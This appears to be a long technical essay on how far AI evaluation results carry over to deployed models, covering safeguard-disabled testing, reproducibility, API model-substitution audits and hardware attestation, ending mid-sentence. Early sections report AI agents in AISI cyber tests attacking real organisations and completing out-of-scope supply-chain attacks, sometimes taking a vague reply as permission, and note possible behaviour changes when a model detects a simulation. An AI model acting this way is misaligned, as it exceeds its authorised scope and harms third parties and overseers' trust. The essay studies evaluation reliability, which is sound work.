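Some developers release a model at two levels of access, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Fable 5.1 is based on the restricted Mythos tier, whose full cyber capability is available only through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected partners. Google offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which has looser cyber restrictions, only to vetted defenders.

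Suppose two versions of a model differ only in that one has a classifier that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier can't give the model an ability it lacks, so if the unrestricted version fails a hacking test, the restricted version should fail it too, apart from chance. If the unrestricted version passes, the result shows what someone could do after getting around the classifier, but not how often ordinary customers will succeed. We can infer little about the unrestricted version from a low score for the restricted one.

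AISI's tests often use the less restricted configuration. In July 2026 AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Of 19 such actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* points out that neither model is on sale in the configuration tested. The incident is good evidence that agents in those configurations can behave this way, but customers can't use it to estimate how often the public versions would.

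Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI turned off the model's cyber classifiers and tested whether it would attack targets outside the scope of a simulated security exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software it relies on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. OpenAI released Astra with safeguards designed to block such attacks, so the 29.2% figure doesn't estimate the public version's rate. It does show that protection depends heavily on those safeguards, at least in situations like the simulated one. AISI also warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

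The result depended just as much on the instructions. OpenAI's system card reports the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when AISI's instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) after AISI ruled it out more explicitly. The test's list of dependencies should therefore include the wording of the scope and the automated reply Astra got when it asked for permission. That reply told Astra to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

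Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains why one account gives 12% and the other 29.2%. AISI may have tested a different checkpoint, changed the test or counted attacks differently. A record with hashes for the model and the test would narrow down the cause. As it is, readers can't treat either figure as a correction of the other.

Safeguards inside the weights can have a similar effect. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many questions, and counting refusals as correct raises the score to 90%, a cautious upper bound on what it might give someone who overcame the refusals. Astra is therefore below the baseline if a policy concerns what the model gave the testers, but might be above it if the policy concerns what the model could give once the refusals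 are overcome.

### The same model under another test

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts it with the Foundation's lower score, given there as 63%.

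Both scores can be correct. The lower one is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models tested under the Standard harness. The higher one shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's context management, so it may be more relevant to customers who use those features. Customers whose software manages context differently can't assume they will get either score. A headline comparing Astra's 99.9% with a competitor's score under the Standard harness would attribute to the model a difference that may come from the harness.

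Even small changes to a test can shift its scores. OpenAI says that slight changes to the scoring and infrastructure of ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, slightly raised the scores. It also warns that scores from earlier system cards are usually not directly comparable with those in Astra's, because its policies, graders and data sets change. The older models' scores in Astra's card may also come from later versions of those models.

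Testing old models again can show whether their results carry over to a new version of an evaluation. When METR (2026) added tasks and moved its time-horizon tests to new infrastructure, it published new estimates for many earlier models. Most fell within the previous margins of error, which gives some assurance that the old results carried over, but METR could know that only after the reruns.

A result can also depend on a fault in the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without a planted route for attackers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, solved it in every run that finished. But a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6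 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to fix this in future versions. The result should carry over to a network with similar defences where the attacker is already inside, but it doesn't show that the models can solve the corrected version.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar restriction. Astra found and exploited a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from such flaws. The exploit alone wouldn't completely compromise a normally configured browser.

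Sometimes a developer discovers such a fault only after publication. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's rules for valid evidence don't cover withdrawn results, so a release gate could keep accepting a signed pass from a misconfigured run until the pass expired. The tester should be able to sign a withdrawal, and the gate should check for one.

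### Who decides that a change is immaterial?

Even with perfect lists, somebody has to judge borderline changes. Correcting a spelling mistake in M's system prompt probably won't affect its refusals, but the prompt is on the list and its hash has changed. The developer knows most about the change and can judge it quickly, but it also saves time and money if it decides that no new test is necessary.

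Mukhopadhyay and Nalla allow exceptions to exact matching, such as for formatting changes in a configuration file, but only if the policy states them, where others can review them. For M, the policy could let a result carry over when the developer splits the same weights into different files, since software can check that every number is the same. It probably shouldn't contain a general exception for "minor" prompt changes, because nobody can tell whether a change is minor by comparing files.

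If no exception covers a change, the person or body responsible for the test should decide whether the result carries over, preferably someone outside the team that wants to release the model. They could sign a short statement that gives the hashes of the old and new configurations, describes the difference, and explains why the result still holds. An auditor could then find and challenge the judgement, which is much harder when the only record is a phrase such as "near-final, representative version".

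The evidence should match the kind of change:

- If the developer changes code, a trace of what the test actually loads can show that the test never used the changed part.
- If it changes a prompt, classifier or setting, both versions should go through at least a sample of the test under the same harness.
- If it trains the weights further, the safest course is to repeat the test, since nobody can tell from the changed numbers which behaviours are still the same.

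The margin between the score and the pass mark matters too. M refused exactly 95% of the requests, so a tiny decline would make it fail, whereas a model that refused 99.5% could lose a few points and still pass. Even a small change to the prompt would therefore justify a full rerun for M.

Some important tests need only a modest amount of computing money to rerun, although cost is the usual argument against rerunning. The median run of Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security. At that price, all 12 runs would cost about $2,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Access and time are probably harder to arrange. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and AISI told OpenAI that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis of how easily Astra's reasoning can be monitored.

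An outside tester can prepare before a release and then test the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. Because CAISI found the vulnerabilities in the released version, nobody had to argue that the result carried over from an earlier one. But customers may already be using the system when the tester finds a problem, so the most serious tests still need to be run on the final candidate before release.

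## Can a pinned result be repeated, and can a change be detected?

Suppose another team reruns M's refusal test in June, using the same 1,000 requests, grader and model name, and counts 935 refusals instead of the 950 counted in March. M may have changed, or the two runs may differ by chance. The team can't tell which without knowing how much M's results vary when nothing has changed.

### What counts as repeating a result

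The strictest standard is that M gives the same 1,000 replies, character for character, so their hash matches the one in the March record. A looser standard is that the scores agree within their margin of error. If M's true refusal rate is 95%, two runs with fresh requests will usually differ by no more than about 19 refusals. An even looser standard is that another team, using its own requests and grader, reaches the same conclusion, such as that M refuses nearly all harmful requests.

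A result can meet one of these standards and fail another. M could word every reply differently in June and still score 950. Scores of 950 and 944 agree well within the margin, but if the pass mark is 95%, M passes one run and fails the other. An auditor who suspects that someone invented the replies would want exact repetition, while a regulator will usually care more about the conclusion.

### Why the same weights can give different text

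The same prompt often produces different text when it is run again, even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. This happens because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the sum. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different sums.

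Thinking Machines Lab argues that the operations that produce a language model's reply rarely depend on which of a chip's many cores finishes first. When it repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, every result was identical. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that replies to the same prompt vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order.

The order of addition depends instead on how many requests the server processes together. With many requests, each core can compute a whole sum for one request. With only a few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the parts. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the service is, which users can't see or control. A different chip or software version can also change the result.

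These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding decides which one ranks higher, and all the later text builds on that choice. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

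### What identical replies cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the software divide each sum the same way no matter how many requests it is handling. When a calculation covers 1,000 earlier tokens, for example, the software always splits them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

The new version is slower. In a separate test with a smaller Qwen model, it took 55 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies, compared with 26 seconds for the ordinary software. Thinking Machines Lab cut the time to 42 seconds by improving one component. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. LMSYS also made random sampling repeatable by giving each request a seed, so evaluators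 don't have to use temperature 0.

At that point LMSYS's version didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and it guaranteed identical results only on one or two chips. These limits ruled out large models such as DeepSeek-V3. They were limits of the software, since Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* later described making separate training and serving programs produce bit-for-bit identical results on a small Qwen model.

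M's developer could run its official tests in such a mode and record the chip and software versions. An auditor with access to the same setup could then regenerate the 1,000 replies and check their hash. Outsiders using an ordinary API can't do this unless the provider offers the mode.

Exact repetition also does not measure the margin of error. If the developer runs the same 1,000 requests ten times in this mode, it gets 950 refusals each time, but it still has only one sample of 1,000 requests.

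### Repeated runs of agents

Small differences can grow when a model works as an agent, because each of its many steps depends on the earlier ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a program. They combined three models, two temperature settings and two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools), and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

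Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Most papers report only one run, so a published gain of two or three points may be due to chance.

Temperature 0 didn't make the scores more stable. Qwen3-32B, for instance, scored between 19.8% and 25.2% with one of the scaffolds. Temperature 0 also cut DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore get a score that still varies and understates what the agent can do at its usual setting.

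The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The "search" run looked in a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the "check" run looked through the whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the early difference in wording, though later rounding differences could also have contributed.

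They also calculated how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. This number depends on the standard deviation between runs, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points in their data, with a median of 1.5.

| Difference to detect | Runs if the standard deviation is 0.7 | Runs if it is 1.5 | Runs if it is 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
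| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The smallest numbers are a little optimistic because one run can't show how much an agent's scores vary. A single run is enough only if someone has already measured that variation. All the runs used the same 500 tasks, so these figures don't include uncertainty about how an agent would do on other tasks.

Retries also affect the score. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. This matters for safety tests because an attacker can usually try again. M answers 5% of harmful requests. If it always answers the same ones, five attempts at each request still succeed on only 5% of them. If it is equally likely to answer any request on any attempt, five attempts succeed on about 23%. The score of 950 doesn't show which case is closer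 to the truth, but repeated runs would.

### Comparing two scores

Since even an unchanged model can give different answers, one changed answer is no evidence that the model changed. Testers have to compare many answers. For two runs with *n* requests each, a standard measure is

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of harmful requests that M answered in the two runs, and *p* is their average. If nothing has changed, *z* falls outside the range from −2 to 2 about 5% of the time.

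M answered 50 of 1,000 requests in March and 65 of 1,000 in June. The difference gives a *z* of about 1.4, and an unchanged model would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time, so the team can't conclude that M has changed, or that it hasn't. If M had answered 80 in June, *z* would have been about 2.7, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 5% to 6.5%, the team would need about 3,800 requests in each run.

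The formula assumes that each run used fresh requests. The June team reused the old ones, so if the March testers kept the result for each request, the team can do better by looking at which results changed. Suppose M answered 45 requests in both runs, 5 only in March and 20 only in June. If M were unchanged, switches in the two directions would be equally likely, so the test becomes

*z* = (20 − 5) / √(20 + 5) = 3

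The totals are still 50 and 65, but they are now good evidence of a change. This is a strong reason to keep individual results as well as the totals.

Even then, the team knows only that something in the configuration or the test has changed, not which part. A team that checks M every week at the 5% level should also expect two or three false alarms a year, even if nothing changes.

### Is this the advertised model?

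Refusal counts measure only one behaviour, but other tests compare a model's text more generally to check whether an API serves the model it advertises. These tests matter most for open-weight models, which many companies offer on their own servers. A company can save money by quantizing the weights or sending some requests to a cheaper model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each prompt from the API and from a reference copy of the model. They count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Leaving out some scaling, their measure of the distance between API and reference is

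*D* = matches within the reference + matches within the API − 2 × matches between the two

where each term is an average over pairs of replies. If any two replies match at 12 positions on average, wherever they come from, *D* is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If replies from different sources match at only 9, *D* is 6. To find out whether 6 could be chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two groups and recalculate *D*. The API fails if its *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, so about 5% of faithful APIs fail too.

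Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with about ten replies to each. With 250 replies from each of the two models being compared, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting quantization or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from the full-precision original. It detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even after only 42 training steps and with prompts unrelated to code.

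In the summer of 2024, researchers tested whether 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models gave the same output distributions as the weights Meta had released. Eleven did not, whereas chance alone would produce one or two failures at a 5% error rate. Some endpoints' outputs were further from those of Meta's weights than a completely different model's would have been. The result doesn't show why the endpoints differed. A provider could have quantized the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its sampling code.

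Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several kinds of test and found weaknesses in all of them:

- **Text classifiers.** They trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of a model. The classifiers could not tell quantized models from the originals, with accuracies of 49% to 52%. Earlier work had reached about 98% for telling different models apart.
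- **Asking the model.** Models usually gave the name of their family and developer, but seldom their size or whether they were quantized. A system prompt could also make a model give a false name.
- **Benchmarks.** Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version 77.8%. A provider that keeps its temperature setting secret can also blame a low score on that.
- **Exact comparison at temperature 0.** For 100 prompts, replies from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from a local copy of the model. Rounding would explain at least part of this.
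- **Gao and colleagues' test.** It had less than a 20% chance of detecting 8-bit versions of smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but when only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit version, it did no better than chance.

The last finding is less favourable than the median of 77% that Gao and colleagues reported, probably in part because that median also covers watermarks and cruder quantization, which are easier to detect.

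Cai and colleagues got the strongest evidence from log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible tokens, because these are sensitive to small changes in the weights. But the scores also varied somewhat with the chip and the serving software. To use them, an auditor needs a reference copy of the model and a provider that returns the scores. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none.

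### Replies that the model would hardly write

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the harder case in which a provider substitutes another model for only some requests. The audit examines only the text of the replies, but running it requires the weights of the advertised model.

1. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and gets one reply to each.
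2. They run the advertised model on their own computer and work out how surprising each reply is for it. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the reply is more surprising than the model's own text would typically be.
3. They choose the temperature at which the scores average about zero, since an honest provider may use an unusual temperature or other settings that shift all the replies together.
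4. They count the replies that still score above 3. If there are more than an honest provider's settings could plausibly explain, the endpoint fails.

To set the limit in step 4, Mei and colleagues generated replies locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with various temperatures, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and quantized weights. For one model, the limit was 7 out of 200 replies when they were short and 5 when they were long.

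They tried the audit on 26 real endpoints that they classed as honest, and it wrongly flagged each one at most 6.9% of the time. They classed the endpoints as honest based on the providers' own descriptions and a short check of the temperature setting, so one of these providers could have been cheating undetected. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took up to eight minutes on one chip.

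The table gives the chance of detection when the advertised model is Qwen3.8-27B and another model answers 10% of 200 requests.

| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts sibling | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
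| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The audit is worst at detecting substitution by the previous release of the same model, the case that matters most for version pinning. For long replies from the developer's platform, the chance of detection never exceeded 7%, even when the older version answered a quarter of 400 requests. The study didn't test substitution rates above 25%, so these figures don't cover a provider that replaces the model completely.

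In the same comparison, Gao and colleagues' test never detected a 10% substitution. Mei and colleagues had adapted the test to their own conditions and set its limit to tolerate the same wide range of honest settings. The result shows that the test is poorly suited to this task, but it may still work for the one it was designed for.

Mei and colleagues also count more differences as legitimate than a safety evaluator would. Their audit is designed to ignore temperature changes, and endpoints with 4-bit weights passed it almost every time on short replies. Temperature and 4-bit weights could both affect how often M refuses, so an endpoint can pass as the advertised model even though M's refusal result doesn't hold for it.

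### Has the model changed since the test?

Outsiders usually can't run these audits on a closed model such as Claude or GPT because they have no reference copy of the weights. They can still check whether the service has changed, for example by running Gao and colleagues' test with earlier replies from the same API as the reference.

A comparison over time checks whether the service has changed, whereas an identity test checks which model it is serving. If M's replies in June match those from March, the service has probably stayed the same in the respects tested, but the developer could have been serving the wrong model on both dates. If the replies differ, the developer hasn't necessarily substituted another model, since Ristea and Mavroudis count routine updates and staged releases among the ordinary causes. A match with published weights in June doesn't show what the API served in March.

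In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for changes using *border inputs*, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely. At a low temperature, a very small change in the model can break the tie. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.1. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 52.5%. At temperature 0.1, it rises to 73%, because the model divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A few dozen replies could then reveal the change. With an ordinary prompt, one token may be so far ahead that the reply stays the same.

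The method needs only the output tokens, not weights or log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues easily found border inputs for most of the endpoints they tried. They report that the method performs about as well as the best methods that use log probabilities and costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods. However, rounding has the most effect on near-ties, so auditors have to collect enough replies to distinguish a lasting shift from the usual variation.

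Such a sensitive test may also flag a change that has no practical effect, and it can miss one that does. If M's developer switches off the safety classifier, the model's answers to harmless prompts should not change at all, so neither border inputs nor Wikipedia passages would reveal the switch. Rerunning the refusal test would reveal it, because M would answer about 110 of the 1,000 requests instead of 50 (*z* ≈ 4.9). Anyone relying on a particular result should therefore repeat at least part of the original test, and can use a general test as an inexpensive early warning.

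The testers also have to collect reference replies when they run the original test, because without replies from March they would have nothing to compare with in June. They should spread the collection over several days and times, because a temporary fault, such as the misrouting of Claude requests in August 2025, could distort a sample from a single hour.

### Providers who know the test

All these methods work best when the provider isn't trying to defeat them. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise well-known test prompts, answer those with the genuine model and answer everything else with a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that tunes an updated system to match the old one's answers on the questions it expects auditors to ask. Even unlimited queries may not expose such a provider.

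Auditors can make evasion harder by keeping their prompts secret and making them look like ordinary traffic. Mei and colleagues' audit is harder to spot because it uses prompts from real conversations and sends each only once, whereas ten copies of the same Wikipedia passage are easy to notice. But a method can stop working once it becomes widely known, so a pass is weaker evidence when the provider could have prepared for the test. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software method available to users was reliable against a determined provider, and saw more promise in hardware that can attest which model it is running.

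## Can a provider prove which configuration ran?

A signed manifest shows which files M's developer approved, but not which files its servers loaded. A signed log of M's replies doesn't show this either, because the log comes from the software being checked. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's own crew. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

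The provider can offer stronger evidence than black-box tests do by using a processor that reports which software it loaded, proving the calculation mathematically, or depositing a copy of the system for a later check.

### How a processor attests to software

Hardware attestation needs a *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest. Even the server's operating system can't read or change what is inside. If M ran in an enclave, a customer could check it as follows:

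1. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the code and settings it loads. The result is the *measurement*.
2. The software in the enclave creates a new pair of keys and never lets the private key out.
3. The customer sends a nonce, a random number for this check only.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, the nonce and the enclave's public key together. Its own signing key has a certificate from the manufacturer.
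5. A verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with published *reference values* for the approved software.
6. The enclave signs each of M's replies with its private key, and the customer checks the signature with the public key from step 4.

Without the nonce, the provider could present an attestation from a day when the server still ran the approved software. Without the public key, it could show the customer a genuine attestation from one machine and send replies from another.

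Sokolov tried a similar protocol on a software imitation of a security chip. The verifier accepted a genuine attestation, flagged one in which the model's measurement had changed, and rejected both an old attestation and a forged outcome. The experiment shows that the steps work together, but it can't show how secure real hardware is. The "model" was also only a stand-in value.

The IETF, an internet standards body, has published an architecture that separates the roles of the machine that supplies the evidence, the verifier that checks it, and the party that relies on the result. If M's developer verifies its own servers and tells customers only that the servers passed, the customers still have to trust the developer.

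### What the measurement covers

The measurement usually covers what the enclave loads at the start, and a model's weights are often too large to include. In that case, the measured program has to load the weights later, hash them and report the hash. The hardware therefore identifies only the program, and a verifier has to rely on the program to identify the weights. A badly written program could hash one file and load another, and its attestation would still be genuine.

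Settings can cause the same problem. If the program accepts a new system prompt over the network, M's developer can change the prompt without changing the measurement. The program should either refuse such changes or include a hash of the prompt in what it signs.

From attestation alone, a customer knows only that the server runs a program with a certain hash. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes enclaves for the services that forward requests to AI models, warns that attestation identifies code without showing that it is harmless. For the customer to know what the program does, somebody has to audit the source code, and the build must be reproducible so that others can compile the published source and get the same program and measurement.

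Someone also has to publish the reference values. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes that a public funding agency publish them in a *reference manifest*, a signed and publicly logged list of approved hashes for the model, scoring rubric, prompt and software. Before any scoring begins, an independent verifier compares the enclave's attestation with the manifest.

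For each application, the enclave then signs a record containing a trusted timestamp and the hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input to the model and the output. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the agency used the declared rubric on the file the applicant submitted. The applicant never sees the rubric, so they can't write the next application to suit it.

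The design's description of the log as "preventing retroactive policy changes" is too strong, because a log can expose such a change but can't prevent it. An agency that wants to change its rubric after reading the applications can sign a second manifest and log that too. Anyone who checks the log will see that the second manifest came after the deadline, but a verifier that uses the newest manifest will still accept it. To keep the change from taking effect, the verifier has to reject manifests logged after the deadline. The design favours an independent custodian because the agency would have a conflict of interest if it maintained the manifest itself.

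This design has no prototype or overhead measurements. According to the same source, however, Microsoft's Azure cloud already has a service that runs a language model in an enclave. A public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

### A safety test inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for safety tests. They wanted to solve a problem of mutual distrust, since a developer may not want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor may not want the developer to see the questions. Applied to M, their protocol would work like this:

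1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test program and a data set.
2. An enclave starts, creates a key and attests to its own software. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then encrypt the weights and the test so that only this enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, such as M's refusal rate.
4. It publishes an attestation in a transparency log that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the data.
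5. Customers later use M in another enclave. That enclave fetches the attestation, hashes the weights the developer gives it, and stops if they differ from the tested ones. With each reply, the customer gets an attestation that links the model, the test result, the prompt and the reply.

Most evaluation records lack anything like the last step, which connects the test to the service being sold. Schnabl and colleagues also propose publishing the enclave's software and build scripts so that anyone could rebuild and inspect the test environment, much as with Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

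The researchers' prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, with weights quantized to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with ordinary servers.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
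| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the ordinary four-core server in their table. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of that difference comes from running the model on ordinary processor cores, since the enclave cost only 2.2 times as much as the same cores without one.

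If M were a model of this size and its 1,000 replies averaged 200 tokens, the refusal test would take about 30 hours and cost $11.60 in the enclave, compared with less than 17 minutes and 24 cents on the GPU. An auditor could accept the enclave's time and cost for a small model and a short test, but not for a frontier model.

Newer GPUs have a confidential mode of their own, which is much faster. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 with and without it. The confidential mode reduced throughput from 117 to 99 tokens per second with one request at a time, but only by about 3%, from 971 to 943, with 64 requests at once. A busy provider would therefore lose little throughput, at least with a small model on one chip. But frontier models need many chips, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the H100's confidential mode didn't support several GPUs together. Cai and colleagues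 thought the main obstacle was that providers would have to adopt the hardware and offer attestations.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest a way around the size limit that seems weaker than the rest of their protocol. An enclave quantizes the full model and attests that the smaller version came from it. The developer then tests the smaller version and sells the full one. The attestation doesn't prove that the two behave alike, so someone would still have to judge whether the test result applies to the full model. Their benchmark scores of 51.4% and 58.9% give some reason for caution, though the set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

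### Trusting the hardware

With attestation, the customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. Someone who steals the manufacturer's signing keys or finds a serious flaw in the chips may be able to forge attestations. Researchers have attacked enclaves through side channels (indirect clues such as timing) and by manipulating memory. The signed measurement also covers the machine's firmware (its built-in software), so verifiers can reject versions with known flaws.

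Testers could run M's test on enclaves from several manufacturers and let readers choose which result to believe. A forger would then have to defeat every platform that a reader relies on. But a flaw in any one platform could leak M's weights, so a developer worried about theft might reasonably prefer to use only one.

An attestation also covers only one enclave. M's developer could run ten attested servers for auditors and a thousand ordinary ones for everyone else. Attestation protects customers only if their own software requests an attestation when it connects and sends nothing without one.

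### Receipts for single replies

Customers who want evidence they can keep could use an *inference receipt*, a signed record of one request and its reply. Two individuals have submitted specifications for these receipts to the IETF. Both specifications are Internet-Drafts, not IETF standards, and expire after six months unless someone renews them.

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, defines a receipt for models that run in Amazon's or Intel's enclaves. The version from July 2026 expires on 6 January 2027. Its intended status is "Informational", so it would not become a standard even if the IETF published it. A signature covers every entry, but Tsyrulnikov explains that this shows only that the software in the enclave made the statement. How far anyone can check an entry depends on what else they have:

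| Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and the reply | Hash one's own copies |
| Hash of the model | Compare it with a known hash |
| Measurements of the enclave | Compare them with the attestation that the hardware signed |
| Model version, policy version, time | Nothing to compare them with |

The last row is a problem for anyone who wants to pin a policy. The receipt records the policy version as ordinary text, such as "policy-2026.02", with no hash, so the same label can be reused for a different policy, as with revision labels in Open Policy Agent. Even a hash would not prove that the software applied the policy.

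Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that receipts have other limits. The model's hash identifies files, but it doesn't show the form in which the software ran them or prove by itself that the software loaded them. The attestation usually dates from when the software started, so it can't establish the time of a particular reply. It covers the main processor but not the GPU, where a large model does most of its calculation. A receipt also doesn't show whether other receipts are missing. If nobody has tied the signing key to the attestation, the receipts prove no more than the signed log the customer started with.

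Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed statements that begins much earlier, with the training data, and continues through the weights, any quantized version, the deployment and each reply. Each statement contains the hash of the previous one. For a quantized model, the chain would also record how far the numbers in each layer differ from the original, since unusually large errors could be a sign of tampering. The draft is dated 31 March 2026 and expires on 2 October 2026.

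The deployment statement has a field for a hardware attestation, but Sharif's steps for checking the chain don't include verifying it. A customer who followed them exactly would confirm only that the provider claims to have deployed certain weights. Adding a check of the hardware's signature and measurement would fix this.

*AEX* (2026) proposes signed receipts that link a request to its reply at the edge of the API. A receipt shows which issuer signed the link, but not which model or code ran. A provider can adopt these receipts without moving its models into enclaves. They would stop M's provider from later denying that it sent a harmful reply, which may be all that a customer needs in a dispute.

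### Proofs of the calculation

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. It doesn't require anyone to trust a chip. The developer first commits to M's weights, *W*, by publishing their hash. For a request *x* and a reply *y*, it then proves this statement:

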